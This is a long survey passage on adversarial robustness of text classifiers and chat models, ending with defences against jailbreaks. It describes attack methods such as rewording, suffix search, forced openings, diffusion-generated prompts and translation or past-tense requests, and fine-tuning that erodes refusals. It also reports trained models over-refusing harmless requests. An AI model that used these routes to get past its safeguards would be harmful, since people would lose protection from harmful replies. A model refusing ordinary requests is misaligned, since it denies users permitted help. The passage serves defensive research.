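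| Training data | Entailment, new tests | Entailment, altered inputs | Questions, new sources | Questions, altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.7 | 79.7 | 32.9 | 59.5 |
| With other datasets added | 63.3 | 80.0 | 42.7 | 61.0 |
| Hardest 10% only | 65.8 | 64.3 | 21.4 | 47.4 |

Adding other datasets raised question-answering scores by almost ten points on data from new sources, but by only 1.4 points on altered inputs.

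AFLite filtered the data by removing the 90% of examples that simple classifiers found easiest, on the theory that easy examples tend to contain shortcuts. This raised accuracy on the new entailment tests by four points but lowered accuracy on altered inputs by 15. The entire rise comes from HANS, which supplies three of the ten scores in the average. The other seven average 68.4 with or without filtering. Filtering therefore reduced reliance on one known shortcut without making the model better on new text in general. For question answering, it made both measures worse. Gokhale and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate such methods on several measures, not only on the one they aim to improve.

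Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, asked the same question about larger generative models. They used two prompting methods rather than retraining the models. In the first, the model looks for suspicious or unusual wording and cleans it up. In the second, it rewrites the input to resemble a set of examples. They measured accuracy on two adversarial benchmarks, on product reviews from the Indian retailer Flipkart, and on medical diagnosis. Accuracy under attack and accuracy on new data were unrelated for Llama-2-7B, negatively related for Llama-2-13B and positively related for Mixtral-8x7B.

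These relationships are very uncertain. Each comes from a line fitted to the results of three or four prompting strategies on a few benchmarks, with 300 product reviews and 100 medical cases. The result for Llama-2-7B may also depend on a misprint. In the paper's medical diagnosis results, accuracy and recall are identical in all but one entry, where rewriting gives the 7B model 60% accuracy and 16% recall. The paper also assumes that the reviews and medical cases were new to the models, although Yang and colleagues suspect that Mixtral's training data included text similar to the reviews.

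That difficulty affects most tests of large models, whose training data cover much of the internet. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) argues that some popular pairings of training and test data may no longer reveal much about robustness. It finds that models still do badly on contrast sets, where a small edit, such as replacing "good" with "bad", changes the right answer. A smoothness penalty could even hurt performance on these tests, which require the output to change sharply after a small edit.

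### When the adversary makes a shortcut look safer

Adversarial training can make a model rely more on spurious features, which correlate with the right label in the training data but don't determine it. For example, most film reviews that mention a certain director might be positive, but reviews of the director's next film could be negative.

In a simple example, a classifier has two input features and labels of +1 and −1. The true feature is 0.5 times the label, so its sign always matches the label. The spurious feature is 2 or −2, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time. The adversary may change each feature by up to ε = 0.6.

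The adversary can reverse the sign of the true feature by moving it from 0.5 to −0.1, or remove all its information by setting it to zero in every example. It can reduce the spurious feature only from 2 to 1.4. Under attack, therefore, no classifier can exceed the 90% accuracy that the spurious feature provides.

| Weights (true, spurious) | Accuracy, unattacked | Accuracy under attack | Unattacked, after the correlation reverses |
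|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| (0, 1) | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| (5, 1) | 100% | 90% | 100% |

The last column assumes a new source in which the spurious feature has the right sign only 10% of the time. The accuracy of the classifier that relies on that feature falls from 90% to 10%, without any attack.

Adversarial training with the logistic loss doesn't produce the classifier with weights (5, 1), even though that classifier looks like the best choice. Each unit of weight on the true feature adds 0.5 to the margin but lets the adversary subtract 0.6, so it lowers every worst-case margin by 0.1. The average worst-case loss is 0.62 with weights (5, 1) and 0.47 with weights (0, 1). Training therefore reduces the weight on the true feature to zero, as in the equilibrium that Balcan and colleagues describe for weak features. Ordinary training on the same data would reach 100% accuracy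 by giving the true feature enough weight. Adversarial training with ε = 0.1 would too, because the attack would be too weak to cancel the true feature.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, show that a model's reliance on spurious features also depends on the norm used to bound the adversary's changes. Suppose a spurious feature is nearly a copy of the true one, and a model can put a weight of 1 on the true feature or 0.5 on each. Under an ℓ2 bound, the adversary can shift the score by ε if the weight is all on the true feature but only by 0.71ε if it is split, so training favours splitting it. Under an ℓ∞ bound, the shift is ε either way, and training favours the spurious feature only if its values are larger, as in the example above. They also found that twenty adversarially trained image classifiers relied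 more on backgrounds than ordinary ones did, especially after ℓ2 training.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, find that the effect can also go the other way. They train a linear classifier on clean data, use it to perturb that data, and train a second classifier on the result. They then compare the two on test data in which the spurious feature matches the label only half the time. The outcome depends on the strength of the spurious correlation and on each feature's separability, meaning how far apart it places the two classes relative to its random variation.

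When the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was easier to separate than the true one, training on perturbed data made the second classifier worse under either norm. ℓ∞ perturbations often improved it when the correlation was moderate, and could also help when the correlation was strong if the true feature was easier to separate. ℓ2 perturbations produced no consistent gain. Standard adversarial training, which generates new perturbations at every step, gave a similar pattern.

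The experiments use linear classifiers and artificial data with two features, and none of the results concerns text. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that separability is hard to measure in real data. Their analysis therefore can't yet predict whether adversarial training will help or harm a particular text classifier.

The limited evidence from text doesn't show the predicted harm. FreeLB uses an ℓ2 bound, yet it did slightly better than ordinary training on new sources in both of Kim and colleagues' tasks. On HANS, where the shortcut is a spurious feature, all three of Cheng and colleagues' adversarial versions scored higher than ordinary training. The perturbations may have been too small to cause the harm. Cheng and colleagues started from noise with a length of only 0.001 per token, which is unlikely to erase a useful feature. The much larger perturbations that protect against word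 substitutions could erase one more easily. Testing this would require training text classifiers on data with a planted shortcut, at several values of ε, and then reversing the shortcut in the test data.

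## Does resistance to attack survive new data and retraining?

Some resistance survives on new data, but often much less than on the data used for adversarial training. In the most direct test on text, a gain of about 66 points shrank to about 8 when the attack was run on other collections of tweets. Later training on ordinary data can also remove resistance. Researchers have shown this for image models but have not yet isolated the effect in language models.

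### Three classifiers and three sets of tweets

Omar and Mohaisen (2022), in *Making Adversarially-Trained Language Models Forget with Model Retraining*, used three ready-made classifiers for hateful or offensive language: a BERT model, a RoBERTa model and a hate-speech model called CNERG. The tweets came from the Irony, Hate and Offensive sets of the TweetEval benchmark.

The team attacked each classifier with 200 adversarial examples per run, with up to 1,000 model queries per search. They then retrained all three classifiers on ordinary and adversarial examples from Irony only, and attacked them with Hate and Offensive tweets. The table shows accuracy in percent.

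| Tweets | Model | Unattacked, before retraining | Attacked, before retraining | Attacked, after retraining on Irony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | BERT | 92.63 | 12.67 | 78.35 |
| Irony | RoBERTa | 87.39 | 14.94 | 70.11 |
| Irony | CNERG | 79.17 | 11.00 | 62.98 |
| Hate | BERT | 89.12 | 13.36 | 21.67 |
| Hate | RoBERTa | 86.98 | 11.98 | 18.89 |
| Hate | CNERG | 74.34 | 11.86 | 17.45 |
| Offensive | BERT | 90.57 | 7.98 | 16.65 |
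| Offensive | RoBERTa | 88.00 | 6.84 | 12.92 |
| Offensive | CNERG | 81.98 | 4.58 | 11.83 |

All six scores on Hate and Offensive were higher after retraining, by 8.3 and 8.7 points for BERT and by 5.6 to 7.3 points for the other two models. On Offensive, BERT's accuracy under attack doubled. Omar and Mohaisen nevertheless stress how low the scores on both datasets still are.

Eight points on 200 examples is a difference of about 17 tweets, so much of the change in any single comparison could be due to chance. A real effect is more likely because all six scores rose. The paper doesn't give the number of runs or how much their results varied. Accuracy on exactly 200 examples can change only in steps of half a point, and the reported scores don't fit those steps, so there must have been several runs or a different number of examples.

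### Why the drop is hard to interpret

The Irony test was probably easier than the other two. For Irony, Omar and Mohaisen generated a set of adversarial examples, retrained on some and tested on the rest, so the test examples apparently predate the retrained model. For Hate and Offensive, the paper describes attacking the models after retraining, which can expose weaknesses that remain. A new attack on the retrained Irony model might have lowered the 78.35% considerably.

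The paper also describes the source of its adversarial examples in three ways: as replacement of important words (as in TextFooler), as projected gradient descent, and as a network that writes altered sentences. If the Irony examples had a different source than the others, part of the drop comes from the change of attack.

The task changes along with the tweets. "Lovely, another Monday" is ironic but not hateful, so a model retrained to detect irony may give the wrong answer on Hate without any attack. The paper doesn't report accuracy on unattacked Hate and Offensive tweets after retraining, so the attacked scores are ambiguous. Before retraining, the attack made 85% of BERT's correct answers on Hate wrong. After retraining, that share would be 76% if unattacked accuracy stayed at 89%, but only 64% if it fell to 60%. In the second case, the raw score understates how much of the protection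 carried over.

Despite the title, the experiment doesn't test forgetting. A test would train the protected model on new tweets in the ordinary way and then attack it again on Irony. Omar and Mohaisen do define a quantity for this purpose:

$$\frac{1}{|D'|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D'}\ell\big(f(x,\theta'),y\big)-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ell\big(f(x+\delta,\theta'),y\big)$$

where D is the old data, D′ is the new data and θ′ are the parameters after training on D′. They never measure it, and it would not isolate forgetting if they did. Both terms use the model after retraining, so the formula compares unattacked new data with attacked old data. It could be far from zero even if retraining had left the model's resistance untouched.

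A companion study of sentiment classification, *Quantifying the Performance of Adversarial Training on Language Models with Distribution Shifts* (2022), found that the older WordCNN and LSTM networks were more susceptible to changes in the data than BERT. Omar and Mohaisen quote two of its accuracy scores for adversarially trained BERT, 15.75% on a film-review set they call MR and 19.88% on Yelp. Their reference for MR is the paper that introduced IMDB, so the set may be IMDB, which has longer reviews. These scores are close to BERT's 21.67% and 16.65% on tweets. But Omar and Mohaisen quote no scores for BERT without adversarial training, so the figures don't show how much protection remained.

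### An extra round of ordinary fine-tuning

Further training can change a model's vulnerability even if nobody has trained it against attacks. Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, using three datasets on hate speech, political bias and gender bias. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on 600 examples of the target task. They trained another copy first on 12,000 examples from another of the datasets, then on a small target set of the same kind. They then attacked both copies with TextFooler and A2T.

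The table shows the attack success rate in percent, averaged over the three target tasks and both attacks. The last three models used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones.

| Model | Parameters | Target task only | Other dataset first |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 46.5 | 53.0 |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 41.5 | 49.0 |
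| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 40.6 | 44.7 |
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 43.9 | 48.8 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 40.5 | 45.3 |
| GPT-2 large | 762 million | 44.2 | 44.8 |
| GPT-2 XL (LoRA) | 1.5 billion | 49.5 | 52.1 |
| Gemma 2B (LoRA) | 2 billion | 55.9 | 56.6 |
| Phi-2 (LoRA) | 2.7 billion | 50.0 | 48.8 |

The extra stage raised the attack success rate in 25 of the 30 combinations of model and target task. The average increase across all 30 was about three percentage points. The greater vulnerability did not show up in accuracy on unattacked text. For GPT-2 on gender bias, that accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.1%, while the attack success rate rose from 39.7% to 47.8%.

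Larger models generally changed less. The increase was 6.4 points for BERT-base but 1.6 for BERT-large, and 4.9 for the smallest GPT-2 but 0.6 for GPT-2 large. Exceptions included RoBERTa-large, whose rate on political bias rose from 35.5% to 47.4%. A smaller change doesn't mean a safer model, since Gemma 2B had the highest attack success rate with or without the extra stage. The three largest models were trained with LoRA, so the effect of their size can't be separated from that of the training method.

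Turbal and colleagues came closer to a test of forgetting. They trained BERT on hate speech, political bias and gender bias in turn, then tested it on all three again. When 10% of the training examples were adversarial, the model's accuracy on hate speech had fallen from 75.8% to 69.8% after all three stages, but its accuracy under the A2T attack had risen slightly, from 50.3% to 52.5%.

This is weak evidence that resistance lasts. The adversarial examples apparently continued through all three stages, so the model never trained on ordinary data alone. It also had little resistance to lose. After the first stage, A2T succeeded against it 33.9% of the time, compared with 30.6% against the model trained without adversarial examples.

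The figures are also doubtful. The paper's appendix gives results for the same sequence under TextFooler, and all six of ordinary BERT's accuracies under attack are exactly 23.83 points below the corresponding A2T accuracies. Separate measurements would almost never differ by a constant amount. The table above uses different experiments, whose detailed results don't show this pattern.

### How much carries over in image models

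Image experiments can change the source of the data while keeping the task the same. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on several kinds of picture and tested them on an unseen kind, with the same labels and no further training. The table gives percentage accuracy for models trained on ordinary images and multi-step adversarial ones. "Attacked" means under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

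| Dataset | Familiar, unattacked | Familiar, attacked | New, unattacked | New, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 92.83 | 76.00 | 75.29 | 56.69 |
| OfficeHome | 72.04 | 52.32 | 52.19 | 34.03 |
| VLCS | 79.70 | 58.76 | 69.15 | 47.12 |
| TerraIncognita | 71.62 | 52.85 | 27.53 | 3.96 |

Without adversarial training, accuracy under attack on the new images was at most 0.34%, so much of the protection carried over on the first three datasets. Most of the drop on those datasets came from mistakes the models made even without an attack, not from weaker resistance. On PACS, 82% of correct answers on familiar images stayed correct under attack, compared with 75% on new images. On TerraIncognita, the share fell from 74% on familiar images to 14% on new ones.

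A standard measure of how similar the new pictures looked to the training pictures did not predict how much resistance carried over. Resistance on the original data may be a better predictor. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared 706 image models and found an almost perfectly linear relationship between resistance on the original data and on shifted data.

A low score on new data may also mean that resistance is harder to achieve on that data. Ding, Lui and colleagues altered the pictures in CIFAR-10 without changing what they show, and trained and tested new models on the altered set (*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, 2019). One change pushed pixel values towards black or white, so that a brightness of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 became about 0.91. Models with ordinary training had almost the same accuracy as before. For models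 with adversarial training, accuracy under attack rose from 43.2% to 79.7%, while accuracy on unattacked images fell from 85.4% to 80.0%.

They also give a mathematical example. Suppose that an input is a list of d numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the adversary may change each number by up to ε. If the label depends only on whether the first number exceeds one half, the attack can succeed only on inputs whose first number is within ε of one half, a share of 2ε. If it depends on whether the average exceeds one half, the share is at least

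$$1-\frac{1}{4d\varepsilon^2}$$

because the average of many numbers is nearly always close to one half. With 3,072 numbers, as in a small colour picture, and ε = 0.03, the attack succeeds on 6% of inputs in the first case and at least 91% in the second. Both classifiers make no mistakes on unattacked inputs.

Hate and Offensive might therefore be harder to protect than Irony, whatever the training data. Omar and Mohaisen could have checked this by adversarially training a model on each of them. The 21.67% on Hate after training on Irony would look much better if a model trained on Hate itself reached only 30% under attack than if it reached 80%.

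### What later training can erase

Ru, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning*, did run the missing test, on image classifiers that learned ten tasks in sequence. They measured forgetting by backward transfer:

$$\text{BWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(R_{T,t}-R_{t,t}\big)$$

where T is the number of tasks and R with subscripts T and t is the accuracy on task t after training on task T. Computed on attacked images, this shows how much resistance later tasks removed. If accuracy under attack on the first task is 60% just after learning it and 25% at the end, that task contributes −35 points. The team found that new tasks easily erased the resistance gained from adversarial training or from penalising steep gradients. *Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning* (2023) reports the same problem in models that retrain on some stored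 examples from earlier tasks.

A model can lose its resistance to attack even if its accuracy on the old data doesn't change, so an ordinary accuracy check would miss the loss. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs by the weights (2, 0) and adds the results, and every old example is close to (1, 0), which gives an output of 2. Training on a new task changes the weights to (2, 5). The output for (1, 0) is still 2, but a perturbation of 0.1 in the second input, which previously had no effect, now changes the output by 0.5.

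Ru and colleagues' proposed remedy restricts each update to directions that leave the model's outputs on old examples, and how fast those outputs change with the input, nearly unchanged. On four image benchmarks, this preserved resistance to attack better than existing defences combined with existing methods against forgetting. But the restrictions leave less room to learn new tasks, and the method worked only against slightly smaller perturbations than researchers usually test.

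For language models, the closest evidence concerns chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned such models on 100 harmless examples. The share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. Choosing training examples that conflicted less with the safety training did not prevent this increase.

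The models still had the information needed to refuse. The signal for refusing grew stronger through the middle and late layers, but the signal for complying rose earlier and reached a higher level, so the refusal signal never exceeded it. A few safety examples restored the refusals, and starting the answer with a fixed refusal phrase cut the rate of unsafe answers by 50% without any training.

More safety training before fine-tuning may help. *LoX* (2025) compares models given different amounts of safety training and then fine-tuned on mathematics problems. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 33% with 22,500 safety examples and 15% with 65,600. But the models in both studies learned to refuse through ordinary safety training, not adversarial training. Fine-tuning would plausibly weaken adversarially trained language models too, but neither study tested this.

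### An experiment to separate the causes

An experiment on film reviews could separate the effects of new inputs, a new task and forgetting. It would start with two copies of the same pretrained model, one fine-tuned normally to classify sentiment and the other adversarially trained on the same reviews. Protection on any test set is the normally fine-tuned copy's attack success rate minus the adversarially trained copy's. The experiment would run every row of this table on both copies.

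| Cause to isolate | Further training | Attacked test data |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | None | Held-out film reviews, labelled for sentiment |
| New inputs | None | Restaurant reviews, labelled for sentiment |
| New task | A new output layer, with the rest of the model frozen | The same film reviews, labelled for whether they discuss the acting |
| Forgetting | Ordinary training of the whole model on restaurant reviews | The original film reviews, labelled for sentiment |

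Three controls would rule out other explanations. A new output layer might reduce resistance by itself, so another pair of copies should get a new layer for the original sentiment task. Any further ordinary training might also weaken resistance, so another pair should train for the same number of steps on unaltered film reviews. Finally, a model adversarially trained on restaurant reviews would show how much resistance is achievable on those reviews, which addresses the problem that Ding and colleagues raised.

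Suppose the attack succeeds against 80% of the ordinary copy's correct answers on film reviews and 40% of the protected copy's, so the protection is 40 points. If the protection is 30 points on restaurant reviews before any retraining, the new inputs account for a loss of 10 points. If it is 10 points on the original film reviews after training on restaurant reviews, retraining accounts for a loss of 30. If copies trained further on film reviews instead lost 25 points, most of the 30-point loss would come from stopping adversarial training rather than from the restaurant reviews.

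The attack would have to be rerun against every model, because stored examples may fail against a retrained model that is still easy to fool. With 200 attacked reviews per model and success rates near 40%, the difference between two models has a margin of error of almost 10 percentage points, compared with about 3 for 2,000 reviews. Several training runs would also be needed.

As a last step, researchers could follow Guo and colleagues and give the retrained model a small number of adversarial film reviews. If the model regained its resistance much faster than an ordinary model could learn it, retraining had probably suppressed the resistance without erasing it, and a short refresher after each update might be enough to maintain it.

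## Does adversarial training protect large generative models from prompts it did not cover?

Adversarial training protects large generative models from some attacks not used in training, but the protection often fails when prompts differ more from the training data. On Llama3-8B, a chat model from Meta, three leading methods each kept the success rates of four common attacks at or below 15%. When the tests added prompts from a different kind of language model, at least one attack succeeded on 77% to 94% of harmful requests. A method that trains on more varied prompts reduced this to 36%. All four methods also made the model refuse many harmless requests.

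### Refusing a request instead of keeping a label

A sentiment classifier should keep its label when an attacker changes a few words, while a chat model should refuse a harmful request however the attacker phrases it. Researchers call a prompt that gets past the refusal a jailbreak.

A chat model writes its reply one token at a time, and the probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For each harmful prompt x, the training data contain a harmful reply y⁻ and a refusal y⁺. Averaged over the prompts, the usual objective is

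$$\min_{\theta}\ \log p_\theta(y^-\mid x+\delta)\;-\;\log p_\theta(y^+\mid x+\delta)\;+\;\lambda\,R(\theta)$$

where δ is the perturbation that the inner step found by making the harmful reply as likely as possible. As in TAT, the search aims at one particular wrong output. The first term pushes the model away from the harmful reply. If the probability of that reply falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the term falls from −2.3 to −6.9. The second term pulls the model towards the refusal.

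A model could do well on both terms by refusing everything, so R penalises changes in ordinary behaviour. R is either the usual loss on harmless conversations or the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and new models' outputs on those conversations. λ sets the weight of R.

Word substitutions have to preserve a prompt's meaning, but perturbations under this objective don't, because a harmful reply is unwanted whatever prompt produced it. However, the model has to learn to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones using few examples. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports that earlier work perturbing a model's internal activations used only 500 to 4,500 harmful examples.

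### Searching over vectors instead of text

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) perturbed the embeddings of the prompt's tokens instead of changing its text. They searched for the perturbations using ten gradient steps and limited each token's perturbation to between 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding.

R2D2, an earlier method, searches for damaging strings of tokens. It has to run the model on many candidate tokens, so one adversarial example takes 2,570 passes through the network, compared with 20 for the embedding search. Over a whole training run, R2D2 needed at least 299 times as much computation as the embedding methods.

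Training on embeddings improved resistance to attacks made of real text. When the team ran the same fine-tuning on Google's Gemma model without perturbations, resistance did not improve, so the perturbations were necessary. The team did not test random noise, which sometimes improved classifier accuracy as much as adversarial perturbations did. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under a text attack. The reported p-value of 0.0075 is what four data points would give, so the correlation is weak evidence that one kind of resistance predicts the other.

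The measured resistance also varies between laboratories. Xhonneux and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B, another open chat model, against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewords the request. PAIR succeeded 10% of the time after continuous training and 40% after R2D2. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues later tested released versions of both models in *MixAT* (2025) and found the reverse, with PAIR succeeding 42.5% of the time after continuous training and 7.5% after R2D2. Each group used only 40 harmful requests.

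Xhonneux and colleagues also noticed that the trained models relied too much on how a request was phrased. The harmful requests in the training data are mostly commands, and the models tended to refuse commands and answer requests phrased in other ways, regardless of whether the request was harmful. The R2D2 model even refused "Tell me a story".

### Perturbing the middle of the network

Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's internal activations, the numbers that its layers pass to one another. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* that these activations represent more abstract features than the embeddings do, so perturbing them during training might remove a harmful behaviour more thoroughly. They perturb four evenly spaced layers, with a separate limit on the size of the perturbation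 at each, and only at the prompt's token positions.

The team combined this with perturbed embeddings and tested the combined method on Llama3-8B. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over three runs. "Forced opening" means the attacker supplies the first words of the reply.

| Training | Rewording (PAIR) | Forced opening | Suffix search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 48.8 | 19.7 |
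| Refusal training, no adversary | 14.3 | 13.5 | 3.9 |
| Refusal training with embedding and latent adversaries | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.9 |

Refusal training without an adversary accounts for most of the gain against the last two attacks, but it didn't help against rewording. Training with the adversaries improved resistance to all three attacks but lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 63.8% to 61.3%.

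### Starting from reworded prompts

A small region around one prompt's embeddings contains few other real prompts, just as a ball around "good" may not contain "decent". Dékány and colleagues therefore combined the two kinds of search. For about half of the training batches, MixAT first rewords the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies and then perturbs the embeddings of the new wording. The set of allowed inputs becomes

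$$\{\,x'+\delta\;:\;x'\in\mathcal R(x),\ \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

where 𝓡(x) is the set of rewordings of x.

They measured the share of harmful requests on which at least one of their attacks succeeded. This worst-case rate is more informative than an average because an attacker needs only one method that works. On Llama3-8B, the rate was 82.5% after training on perturbed embeddings alone, 70% after training on rewordings alone and 25% after training with MixAT. Training on the two kinds of example separately gave 37.5%, so perturbing the reworded prompts seems to help, though the difference is only five of the 40 requests.

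Training also required updating the adversarial examples as the model changed. When the team generated them all in advance from the original model, the worst-case rate rose from 25% to 52.5%. Adding a small share of examples found by searching over text to MixAT lowered the rate to 15%, but raised the estimated training cost from about $8 to $64.

### Two sources of error

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that most of this work concentrates on fixing a weak inner search, which misses damaging perturbations close to a training prompt. It gives less attention to a second problem, which is that the training prompts cover too little of natural language. A stronger search near an English command doesn't help when the request is in another language or in the past tense, and simple changes like these have got past the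 refusals of safety-trained models.

Ideally, training would reduce the population risk R_pop, the average worst-case loss over all the prompts that might naturally lead to a harmful reply. In practice, it reduces the average over a fixed list of prompts. The two averages can differ greatly if the list is short and its prompts are similar.

Hu and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of dangerous prompt. The first kind, which includes most of the prompts found by gradient search, exploits a quirk of one model and rarely works on other models. The second kind is a natural lead-in to a harmful reply, so it tends to work on many models that learned from similar text.

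### Writing a prompt to fit the reply

Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), generates prompts of the second kind with a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model writes from left to right and predicts a reply from a prompt. A diffusion model learns to fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text, so it can also start from a reply and produce prompts that might have come before it.

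For each harmful behaviour in the training set, the team generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best against the model they wanted to protect, 1,600 in all. They then applied continuous adversarial training to these prompts:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{y^-}\ \mathbb E_{x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y^-)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\ \ell_{\text{adv}}(x+\delta)\Big]+\lambda\,R(\theta)$$

The symbols 𝔼 stand for averages over harmful replies and over the prompts generated for each reply, and ℓ_adv contains the "away" and "towards" terms. The generated prompts address poor coverage, and the inner search addresses the weaknesses around each prompt. The team set practically no limit on the size of δ and restricted only the number of search steps, as Li and colleagues did with FreeLB++.

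A theorem supports replacing real prompts with generated ones. If R_diff is the worst-case loss averaged over the generator's prompts, then

$$|R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)-R_{\text{diff}}(\theta)|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

Here M is the largest absolute value of the loss, and ε is the generator's error, not the size of a perturbation. This error is the total variation distance between the distributions of real and generated prompts for a harmful reply, averaged over replies. If the prompts fall into a few distinct types, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between each type's probabilities among real and generated prompts.

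Suppose that 70% of the real prompts for some reply are direct requests, 20% are in the past tense and 10% are in another language. A generator that produces these in shares of 80%, 20% and 0% has an error of 0.1. If losses lie between −1 and 1, then under the bound the average losses on real and generated prompts can differ by at most 0.2. They differ by exactly that much if the loss is −1 on direct requests and 1 on translated ones. The proof uses the same reasoning, that moving a share ε of the probability from one prompt to another can change the average loss by at most 2Mε.

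The theorem assumes, without proving, that the generator is accurate, and ε can't be measured directly because nobody knows the true distribution of prompts. The theorem also requires a bounded loss, but the logarithm of a probability is unbounded, and Hu and colleagues removed the cut-offs that Xhonneux and colleagues had placed on it. Keeping only the 16 most effective prompts also changes the distribution, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to the training data.

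The bound also applies to an average over prompts, but an attacker can choose which prompt to send. In the example, translated requests make up only a tenth of the average, but the model fails on all of them, so an attacker who discovers this can send translated requests every time.

### The worst-case results

Hu and colleagues tested the models on 100 harmful requests from a different benchmark than the one used for training. The table gives attack success rates in percent. The random edits attack scrambles and recapitalises text. The diffusion prompts come from the same technique that DAT uses in training. "Any" counts requests on which at least one attack succeeded, including a fifth attack that repeats the plain request 1,000 times.

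| Model | Training | Suffix search | Rewording (PAIR) | Random edits | Diffusion prompts | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama3-8B | Continuous (embeddings) | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| Llama3-8B | Latent | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 |
| Llama3-8B | MixAT with text search | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 |
| Llama3-8B | Diffusion prompts, no inner search | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 |
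| Llama3-8B | DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 92 | 45 | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Continuous (embeddings) | 9 | 14 | 11 | 92 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MixAT with text search | 5 | 2 | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 14 | 18 |

A request counts as broken if any of up to about a thousand attempts succeeds, so these rates are much higher than the share of individual prompts that work.

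In their own tests, Dékány and colleagues measured worst-case attack success rates of 15% and 5% for the MixAT models whose rates are 77% and 75% here. The two evaluations also used different requests and judges, but the other attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time, so nearly all of the difference comes from the diffusion prompts. A low worst-case rate therefore shows robustness only to the attacks tested.

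DAT's large advantage is against prompts from the technique that produced its training data, much as training on AddSent helped most against AddSent. Against the other attacks on Llama3-8B, it did about as well as ordinary continuous training. Hu and colleagues motivate DAT with prompts that are translated or put in the past tense, but none of the five attacks specifically tests either change. They argue for a wider benefit because diffusion prompts written for Llama3-8B also worked on five other models, more often than prompts from suffix search or random edits did. Resisting diffusion prompts therefore probably removes a weakness that many models share.

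The ablations support the claim that training needs both the inner search and the diffusion prompts. Without the search, the model resisted diffusion prompts but failed against random edits 88% of the time. With the search but no diffusion prompts, it resisted random edits but failed against diffusion prompts. Raising the number of diffusion prompts per behaviour in training from 1 to 16 cut the success rate of such prompts from 54% to 22%. The final rate is lower than the 32% in the table, but the models in the experiment that varied the number of prompts also answered fewer harmless requests.

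The choice of prompts mattered more than their number. After training on the 16 least effective of each 1,000 prompts, attacks still succeeded 61% of the time, more often than after training on a single effective prompt. Hu and colleagues conclude that the training prompts must come from the natural distribution of harmful prompts. But they ranked the prompts by their effect on the target model, so the experiment may show only that the training prompts must be effective attacks.

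Attack success rates are also uncertain because an automated grader decides which replies count as harmful. Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Honeypots*, wrote replies that stay on the harmful topic but contain nothing usable, and found that common graders often gave them high scores for harm. Sheshadri and colleagues read some of their own results and estimated that, in some cases, most of the attacks counted as successful had not succeeded. The true success rates may therefore be lower than reported, by amounts that differ between defences.

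### The cost to harmless requests

XSTest contains 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. In tests by Hu and colleagues, Llama3-8B answered 66.0% of them before adversarial training and 46.4% after DAT. The diffusion prompts don't seem to have caused the drop on this model, because the score was also 46.4% with continuous training alone, 44.4% with latent training and 45.6% with MixAT. On Qwen2.5-14B, the score fell from 74.8% to 54.4% with continuous training and to 46.4% with DAT.

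The loss may be larger than these figures show. Dékány and colleagues found that Llama3-8B answered 98.0% of the same requests before training and 47.6% after MixAT with text search. Their score for the trained model is close to the earlier one, but their score for the original model is 32 points higher, so they measured a drop of about 50 points rather than 20.

Knowledge tests can miss this problem. Llama3-8B's MMLU score was 63.8% before DAT and 63.9% after it. Xhonneux and colleagues explain that such tests usually leave out the chat template, the markers that indicate to a model that it is answering a user. A model may refuse most questions in conversation and still pick the right option when the template is missing.

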